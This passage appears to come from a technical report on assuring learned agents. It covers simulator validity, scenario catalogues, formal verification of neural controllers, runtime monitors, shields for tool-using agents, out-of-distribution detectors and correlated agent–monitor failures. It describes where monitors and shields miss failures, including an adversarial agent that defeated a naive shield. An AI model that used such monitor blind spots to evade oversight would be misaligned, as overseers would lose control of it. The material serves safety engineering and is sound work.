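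Swift's result is strong evidence of transfer to one track under one set of conditions. The corrections depend on the drone, its sensors and the track, so a new track may need new measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, so the drone can fail if, for example, the lighting changes. Human pilots cope with such changes, and they can also continue after a crash at full speed if the drone still flies, which Swift never learned to do.

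### Checking a simulator against reality

To use simulated failures as evidence about real ones, testers need to know how closely the simulated and real failure rates agree. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a way to check this for self-driving cars. They divide the difference between the two estimated rates into three parts: random error in the simulated tests, random error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road. Running more simulations reduces only the random error in the simulated tests.

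In their worked example, testers want the two estimates to agree within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The failures are near misses.

| Step | Near misses | Rate | Calculated chance of agreement within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | |
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

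The improved simulator passes, so the testers run it 50,000 times and find a near-miss rate of 2.83% (95% confidence interval 2.69% to 2.98%). This interval covers only the random error in the simulation. If the simulator may be wrong by up to two percentage points, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%, and more runs would hardly narrow that range.

The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare. A car that crashes in one scenario out of a million will almost certainly have no crashes in 500 real scenarios, so a simulator in which crashes were impossible would match those results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and point out that the simulated and real failure rates can also be equal when the failures themselves are completely different. They conclude that trust in a simulator has to rest partly on the quality of its physics and how its developers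 built it. They also suggest treating the omission of a real hazard as a worse error than a simulated crash that could never happen, because the omission can lead to deaths while the impossible crash wastes some engineering time.

### Learned world models as test environments

A world model is a network that learns from data to predict what will happen after an action. Developers can use one as a simulator without programming the physics or building each object by hand. Google DeepMind's robotics team tried this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They further trained Veo, the company's video generator, on robot recordings so that it could start from a picture of a scene and a series of robot movements and generate a video of the result. The policy under test then uses that video to choose its next movements.

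The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. In 80 combinations of scenes and instructions similar to the training data, the model ranked eight policies accurately. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low.

They also edited the starting pictures to add a coloured cloth as a new background, an unfamiliar soft toy or a new object to pick up, then built the same scenes in reality. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the new object would reduce success most, the cloth less and the toys least. It also showed that one reason for the failures was that the robot reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was asked to put a pink brush in a bowl. They used the same technique to look for dangerous behaviour in scenes with hazards such as knives, and reproduced some examples on the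 real robot.

A developer can use such a model to choose between policies and to find failures worth investigating. It cannot yet be relied on for a failure probability, because the success rates it predicted were wrong even in familiar scenes. These errors made the robots look worse than they were, but they might not for another task or a rarer kind of failure.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that physics simulators can come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid. A learned simulator, or world model, instead depends on its data and on how well it generalises. Its video can look realistic and still get cause and effect wrong. A world model's results are good evidence only to the extent that the model is independent of the agent and covers the conditions in which the agent will be used. If both learned from recordings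 without glass roofs, for example, the agent may misjudge the reflections and the world model may still show a safe landing, so the test would miss both errors.

### Scenario catalogues and the chance of an unlisted scenario

Developers of self-driving cars often test against a catalogue of scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. Zhao and colleagues describe four levels of detail for these scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, and an abstract scenario puts that description into a form a computer can read. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as a speed between 30 and 50 kilometres per hour, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that testers can run it.

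If testers know how often each logical scenario occurs in use and how often the car fails in it, they can use the failure-probability formula to calculate a failure probability for each scenario. Many developers instead report what share of the scenario catalogue they have tested. Zhao and colleagues object that the remaining risk can't be determined even from complete coverage, because coverage doesn't measure how often each scenario occurs or how often the car fails in it.

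Testing from a catalogue doesn't always find faults faster than ordinary driving, either. Suppose a catalogue has 100 scenarios, testers run each equally often, and the car has one fault that occurs in only one of them. If that scenario makes up one in 10,000 of those met on the road, testers meet it 100 times as often with the catalogue as in ordinary driving. If it makes up a fifth, they meet it a twentieth as often. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison and conclude that neither method is always better.

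The sum over scenarios also leaves out everything the catalogue doesn't list. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total encounters

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and 50 types occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The reasoning is that if one of the recorded encounters were removed at random, the chance that it was the only one of its type would be 50/10,000. Such an encounter would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

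Unlisted scenarios can easily account for most of the risk even if they make up only 0.5% of encounters. Suppose the car fails in one in a million encounters with listed scenarios and one in 100 encounters with unlisted ones. Unlisted scenarios then cause 50 failures per million encounters overall, about 50 times as many as listed ones. If nobody knows how the car handles unlisted scenarios, the distance bound allows an overall failure rate of up to about 0.5%. The Good-Turing formula estimates how often new types of scenario will occur, but not how dangerous they are. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may recognise some of them during use.

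The formula gives an estimate of zero if every type in the record has occurred at least twice, but the catalogue may still be incomplete. A type that makes up 0.03% of encounters has a 5% chance of being absent from a record of 10,000 encounters.

The formula also assumes that the recorded encounters are independent draws from the operational profile. If several cars pass the same overturned lorry, each will record it, so it won't count as a type seen once and the estimate will be too low. Conditions can also change. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a hospital robot that switches from working with staff to working with patients. If the records were made before such a change, the estimated chance of meeting a new type applies to the old conditions.

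The estimate also depends on how finely the catalogue divides encounters. If its types are as broad as "a vehicle cuts in", a fleet will soon have encountered that type thousands of times, and hardly any type will have occurred only once. If the catalogue separates cut-ins by speed, gap, weather and type of vehicle, many combinations will have occurred once and the estimate will be much higher. A developer can therefore make a catalogue look nearly complete by using broad types, but the tests of each type then have to represent more variation. A broad type such as "vehicle merges in a roundabout" would not have distinguished the rare case in which the Autoware car got stuck from other merges.

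## What formal verification proves about a neural controller

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For a delivery drone, the specification might be that the policy never commands a fast descent below two metres, and the set might be all heights up to 50 metres combined with all winds up to 15 metres per second. Unlike a test, which tries some of these combinations, a proof covers all of them, including any that would occur once in a billion landings.

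Suppose the policy breaks the rule only in a band of wind speeds that makes up a billionth of the range. Random testing would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of hitting that band. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs and violations, doesn't rely on chance and can find the band if it has enough time.

A proof can also limit the probability of failure. If the specification rules out every failure inside the set, the agent can fail only outside it. Suppose that, according to weather records, winds exceed 15 metres per second at one landing in 10,000, and that nothing else takes the drone outside the set. The drone then fails on at most one landing in 10,000. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion landings, the set would have to include all but one in a billion actual landings.

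### A network with two neurons

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes each neuron's range separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same x. The first neuron outputs 2 only when x is 2, and the second then outputs 1, so y is 1.

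Splitting the set at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second neuron is zero, so y = x, which ranges from 0 to 1. Above 1, both neurons are positive, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the claim.

Verifiers automate this with branch-and-bound. They calculate limits on the output for the whole set of inputs, and stop if those limits prove the specification. Otherwise they look for an input that violates it. If they find none, they split the set, or split the problem into cases where a particular neuron is on or off, and repeat the procedure on each part.

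Tighter limits reduce the number of splits needed. Bound propagation calculates these limits layer by layer, and its linear form bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below x − 1. So y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. These limits match the true range without any split. Using 0 as the lower line instead of x − 1 would have given an upper limit of 2. Modern verifiers adjust the lines automatically, but in a network with thousands of neurons the limits are usually still wider than the true range, so the verifiers still have to split.

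### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Running the network quickly checks a proposed violation, but no known method can quickly find a violation, or rule one out, in every case. The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), some neurons check the puzzle's conditions, and others reject values between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the network can produce a certain output is then as hard as solving the puzzle.

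Verifying a network may usually be easier than the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving sets of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its value before and after the function, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only after correcting it five times. After splitting about 10% of the neurons, the algorithm could often determine the state of all the others.

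Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system originally looked up each advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

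Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many independent encounters would show only that the failure probability is below about two in a million, at 95% confidence. The table gives some of the results from Reluplex.

| Specification | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
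| If it is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

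### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 verifiers on the same problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving that the specification held in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

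Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, spending less than two minutes on each. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first specification in the table above for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected problems.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Violations | Settled |
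|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone, since the largest network was easier to verify than transformers with a two-thousandth of its parameters. The type of calculation inside the network also matters, and so does the size of the input set, which in some of the VGG-16 problems covered changes to only one pixel. The shares also depend on how people chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers and the transformers, they left out problems that a simple method could already solve.

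The result for transformers is less certain than it looks. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a reported proof as wrong only if another verifier finds a valid violation. The people who set the transformer problems had already removed any in which they found a violation. A program that answered "proved" to every problem without checking would therefore also have scored 100%.

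Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such image classifier was right on 83.5% of ordinary test pictures. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of pictures that the classifier would stay right even if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps was right on only 57.2% of ordinary pictures, and its answers could be proved to stay right under those changes for 35.5%.

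### Proofs about the agent and its surroundings

Most of these proofs concern a single decision. A drone makes thousands of decisions during a landing, and each one changes the situation for the next. To prove that a whole landing is safe, engineers need the network and a mathematical model of the drone and the air around it.

Reachability analysis begins with the set of all permitted starting states. The verifier calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every permitted starting state over the steps calculated.

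Small errors in the calculated bounds can grow quickly from step to step. Suppose a drone starts within one metre of the landing pad's centre line, and at each step the policy removes half of its sideways distance x. After ten steps, the drone is within a millimetre of the line. Interval arithmetic puts x between −1 and 1 and the first correction between −0.5 and 0.5. If it treats them as independent, it puts the new distance between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range extends about 58 metres to either side. That range contains the true position but is too wide to prove a safe landing. This is the same loss of information as in the two-neuron example, repeated at every step.

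Better tools track how each state depends on the starting state, so their errors grow more slowly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 tasks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum. CORA settled 21 of the 23 problems it attempted, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of 22. These shares are similar to those for single networks, but the networks in these tasks were far smaller, with at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

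In one unsolved problem, a controller docks a spacecraft. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows so fast that CORA can't prove anything. Another tool, JuliaReach, found a proof when the range of starting speeds was halved. In another unsolved problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

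Dividing the starting set into small pieces also helps but takes time. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor by splitting its starting set into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour. How the controller is trained can make a larger difference. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's ordinary navigation controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states rather than single states.

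### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids the accumulation of errors by reducing the problem to one step. It is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

1. B is zero or less in every permitted starting state.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

Together these imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. Suppose gusts can push the drone sideways by up to 0.4 metres per step, and more than two metres from the centre line is unsafe. The function B = |x| − 1, where x is the drone's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, is a barrier certificate. If the drone starts a step within one metre of the line, the policy's correction brings it within 0.5 metres and a gust adds at most 0.4, so it ends the step within 0.9 metres.

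The hard part is finding a suitable function. Researchers can train a second network to serve as B and then verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, for systems described by two to six numbers. Three verifiers settled all 12 and found violations in six. These results show that a trained certificate can't be relied on until someone verifies it. They don't give the error rate for finished certificates, because the set included certificates from both before and after a final round of training. Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct an agent's actions during use.

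### AI-written verifiers and machine-checked proofs

People have begun using AI to write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong.

Machine-checked proofs would address a different problem, whether to believe a verifier that reports success. A reported violation is easy to confirm by running the network on that input, but the competition accepts reported proofs without checking them. Verifiers could instead output a certificate that lists every split and the bounds that settle each part, and a much simpler program could check it. For the two-neuron network, the certificate would have two lines: y = x below 1, and y = 1 above. The checker would catch mistakes whether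 a person or an AI had written the verifier, so certificates become more valuable as AI writes more of this software. Ladner and colleagues note that research on certificates is growing, but describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal.

General proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, which check every logical step of a proof, have trouble with the size of neural networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down may crash a proof assistant, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. The ACAS Xu networks have about a thousandth as many. One could use a proof assistant for the argument about the network's surroundings and a specialised verifier for the network itself, but the complete proof would then depend on the verifier being correct.

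### Whether the specification captures safety

A correct proof shows only that a network meets its specification. One of the ACAS Xu specifications required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the specification was too strict. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the verifier can report success for an unsafe network. For example, a network that always advises a turn would satisfy the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, even if the turn led into the path of a third aircraft.

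Tests need a definition of failure too, as defenders of verification can point out, and a violation at least makes engineers decide what they want. But verification needs that definition in advance, as a formula that gives the right answer even for inputs no one has ever seen. A tester can watch a recording and recognise a failure that nobody had described beforehand.

Engineers may be unable to write such a formula for a car's camera. Suppose the specification is that the car brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and the formula would have to define which combinations of them depict a pedestrian. It would have to include a child half hidden by a van, a man in a wheelchair and a woman carrying a mattress, but exclude statues and posters. If engineers could write that formula, they could use it in the car instead of a network.

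Researchers most often avoid the question by starting from pictures that people have already labelled. They then prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. One set of competition problems uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector must still find the same object after any permitted change, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. Such a proof rules out failures caused by slight noise in that picture, but it doesn't cover the next moment, when the pedestrian has taken a step and many pixels have changed by more than the permitted amount.

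Other specifications describe changes that really happen, such as camera movement. In one set of indoor scenes, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification stayed the same in 93 of 100 problems. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that size, covering one metre along a single line in one scene would take 50,000 such proofs.

Another set of problems adds a second network, an image generator that receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the generated picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the distance the generator received. The engineer therefore doesn't have to define a vehicle in pixels. The verifier proved that the specification held in eight of the 21 problems, found violations in 12, and left one unresolved. However,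 the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. If its training photographs included no wheelchair users, a proof about generated pedestrians would give no assurance about wheelchair users.

The most practical reply is to verify only the part of the system that has a clear specification. Given each object's position and speed, engineers can state precisely that the car must not drive into any of them. ACAS Xu is suitable for verification because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. Engineers still have to test whether the camera notices the pedestrian.

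The same difficulty arises with language. One set of verification problems uses small networks that classify users' messages, for instance to recognise requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each message into a list of numbers. The researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, drew a box around the numbers for those rewordings and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 problems and found that the answer changed somewhere in the box in 662 of them. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. Any proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

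### Whether the model, the inputs and the code match reality

A proof about an agent in its surroundings also depends on the model of those surroundings. The drone's barrier certificate assumes that gusts push it by at most 0.4 metres per step. If gusts pushed it by 0.6 metres per step, the drone could end up 1.1 metres from the centre line, and the proof would no longer hold.

Two tasks in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison show how much such assumptions matter. In one, a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with different accelerations. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one. In the other, a controller swings a pendulum towards the upright position. Three tools modelled the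 controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as designed, and proved that it meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

Some models are themselves learned. In one set of competition problems, verifiers had to prove that a quadrotor's controller is stable, but the problems replaced the equations of the quadrotor's physics with a small network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN found therefore apply to the approximation. Engineers can add a margin for the model's error, such as stronger gusts or a range of possible pilot responses. They then need evidence that the margin is large enough, and a wider range makes the reachable sets grow faster.

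For the proof to apply, sensor readings must be accurate and lie in the verified set. For ACAS Xu, it is easy to check during use that each of the five inputs is within its limits. Accuracy is harder to check. If a sensor reports an aircraft at twice its real distance, the network may give an advisory that is correct for the reported distance but wrong for the real one. Verifiers can allow for small errors by proving that the advisory stays the same throughout a range around each reading. Katz and colleagues tried this at five points and found that errors of up to 0.05 in each input could change the advisory at two of them. Such proofs don't cover a sensor that misses the other aircraft altogether.

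Finally, the program on the aircraft has to behave like the network in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two programs can therefore run the same network and get slightly different outputs, which matters when an output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one version of the software for checking violations, and they acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently on other setups.

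The verifier also rounds its arithmetic and may have bugs. Katz and colleagues said they could not guarantee Reluplex's results because it used rounded arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing violations from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Contributors had deliberately hidden violations in some problems to catch verifiers that report false proofs. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built problems whose answers they could work out in advance, and found several rounding problems and a bug in widely used verifiers.

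Developers of verifiers can address these technical problems by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error, running several independent verifiers, or using one such as PyRAT, which is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Any change to the network, including compressing it to fit the aircraft's hardware, invalidates the proof. But verifying a small network again may take only minutes, whereas a test of millions of flights would have to start over. An assessor who isn't certain of every assumption can still count a proof towards prior confidence in the agent.

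## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers who can't verify a learned policy may still be able to verify a runtime monitor, a much smaller program that watches the agent during use and can hand over control to a fallback controller. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, so it can be far simpler than the agent. If the monitor and the fallback both work, a mistake by the agent may ruin the mission but doesn't cause an accident. This guarantee depends on how much the engineers know about the agent's surroundings.

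### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module before use. The advanced controller, which may be a learned agent, does not need to be certified.

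Suppose a delivery drone must touch down at no more than 2 metres per second, and its baseline controller can slow the descent by 2 metres per second every second. Slowing from 4 to 2 metres per second then takes 3 metres. But the decision module checks only every tenth of a second, and between checks the agent could accelerate the drone downwards at up to 2 metres per second squared. The drone could then lose up to 0.41 metres of height and need up to 3.41 metres to brake. The module must therefore take over if the drone is descending at 4 metres per second and is less than about 3.8 metres above the ground.

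If the drone starts in a state from which the baseline controller can recover, and the module applies this check at every step, the drone never lands too hard. That holds for any policy, so engineers can retrain the agent without repeating the proof. But they need to know how the drone moves, how strong the wind can be and how accurate the sensors are, and they have to work out the set of recoverable states, for example with a barrier certificate. If a heavy parcel reduced the braking to 1.5 metres per second every second, the drone would need about 4.5 metres to brake instead of 3.4, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

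*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitor allows it.

Later versions relax some of the original requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the general idea, which is that the system keeps computing safe escape paths and can always fall back on the latest one. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions. In the traditional design,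 the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back to the learned agent and to retrain it during use.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. This suits agents that choose from a list of actions, such as language-model agents that call tools. Engineers must describe the possible states, say which are unsafe, and list what each action can lead to. If the permitted actions can never lead to an unsafe state, the shield rules out failure. If some of them still can, engineers also need the probability of each outcome, and the shield can only limit the risk.

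Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, built such a shield for agents whose mistakes may be irreversible, such as deleting a database. They describe each state by a few yes-or-no facts, for instance whether the agent has permission to change files. Engineers list the possible results of each tool call, and a program estimates their probabilities from logs, with a margin for sampling error. The program then works backwards from the end of the task:

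highest risk with k steps left = the largest value, over all permitted actions, of Σ P(next state) × highest risk with k − 1 steps left

The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted. Because the formula assumes the most dangerous permitted action at every step, the result applies to any agent behind the shield. A company can therefore switch to a new language model without recalculating the risk. If the risk is too high, the program forbids more actions.

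Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares, nine of them unsafe, where they could calculate the true risk. Using 12,000 logged episodes, they certified at 95% confidence that the shield kept the probability of reaching an unsafe square to at most 7.2%. The true probability for the worst possible agent was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs, and the true risk was below the certified limit every time.

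The certified risk was therefore a correct upper bound but about eight times too high, and the shield blocked about half of the available moves. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk of the same shield fell to 2.3%, which is still much too high for safety-critical use.

Baheri and Wei's second test used a simulated file system whose logs contained no examples of the harmful sequences of actions. A simpler shield, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent still caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield instead assumes the worst about actions that the logs don't cover. With this shield, seven agents caused no harm in 1,050 episodes, including one that caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without it. The episodes alone show only that the agents' average failure rate with the shield is below 0.29%, at 95% confidence.

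The shield made one small language model more useful as well as safer. The model tended to request write permission before getting confirmation for the change. When the shield blocked the request, the model went back for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%.

The certificate depends on the engineers' description of the environment, which must list every possible result of each call and include, as yes-or-no facts, everything about the past that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the yes-or-no fact for confirmation, a statistical test of the logs detected the omission. They acknowledge that passing such a test does not prove a description correct. They also assume that the agent can always halt safely, which may be false halfway through moving a database.

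### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector needs much less information. It learns from recordings of normal operation and scores how unusual each new situation is. Engineers use other normal recordings to set the alarm threshold, so they can control how often the detector raises false alarms while conditions stay normal. But they can't guarantee how many dangerous situations it will detect, because the recordings contain none. They also can't expect it to catch an agent's failures in familiar situations.

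*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It introduced nine kinds of fault, set each detector to flag 95% of the time steps with a fault, and counted how many fault-free steps the detector also flagged. The table gives the lowest false-alarm rate any detector achieved for each fault. Random guessing would give a false-alarm rate of about 95%.

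| Fault | Lowest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0% |
| Sensor readings that drop to zero | 0% |
| Sensor readings in the wrong order | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.6% |
| Craft moves further than normal at each step | 17% |
| Same fault, but growing gradually | 49% |
| Stuck engine control | 51% |
| Craft moves too far only when the main engine fires | 76% |
| Delayed sensor readings | 85% |

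The detectors easily detected readings that looked wrong, but did very poorly on delayed readings, which look normal individually. No detector was best for every fault, and the lowest average false-alarm rate for a single detector was 38%. That average is more relevant to an engineer who doesn't know which fault will occur.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger test, which compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. The paper's new detector, which uses the agent's action to predict how the situation will change, had the lowest false-alarm rate, 12.8% at 95% detection, compared with 22% for the best detector from the earlier test. These figures cover only the four kinds of fault that the researchers could adjust reliably in every task, and leave out delayed readings.

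Even a false-alarm rate of 12.8% is high for an agent that makes many decisions. If a drone makes 2,000 steering decisions per landing, the detector would flag about 256 of them on a normal landing. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm may then come too late. In the earlier test, one detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to a set of normal recordings. After the fault began, 334 steps remained, and the detector took an average of 272 of them to raise an alarm.

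Poor test methods can make detectors look better than they are. Detectors' scores often rise during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault in recordings that had none. The researchers therefore compared each faulty step with the same moment in a fault-free run. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, 2024) had already found that leading detectors missed disturbances that were correlated over time.

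### When the agent and the monitor fail together

Suppose an agent fails on one mission in 1,000, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two events are independent, an accident occurs on one mission in a million. Now suppose that 1% of the agent's failures arise in conditions that also disable the monitor, such as glare on a camera that both of them use. The accident probability is then

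0.001 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 11 in a million

A connection that affects only one agent failure in 100 thus makes accidents 11 times as frequent.

Such a connection is very hard to rule out by testing. To show at 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's failures, engineers would have to see it catch about 3,000 of them in a row. The agent would take three million missions to produce that many failures, as many missions as a direct test of the one-in-a-million claim would need. Engineers can save time by causing failures deliberately, but the failures they cause may not include those that disable the monitor.

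Butler and Finelli make the same argument about programs that back each other up. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the programs are independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000.

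Experiments with less reliable programs have shown that independence can't be assumed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence.

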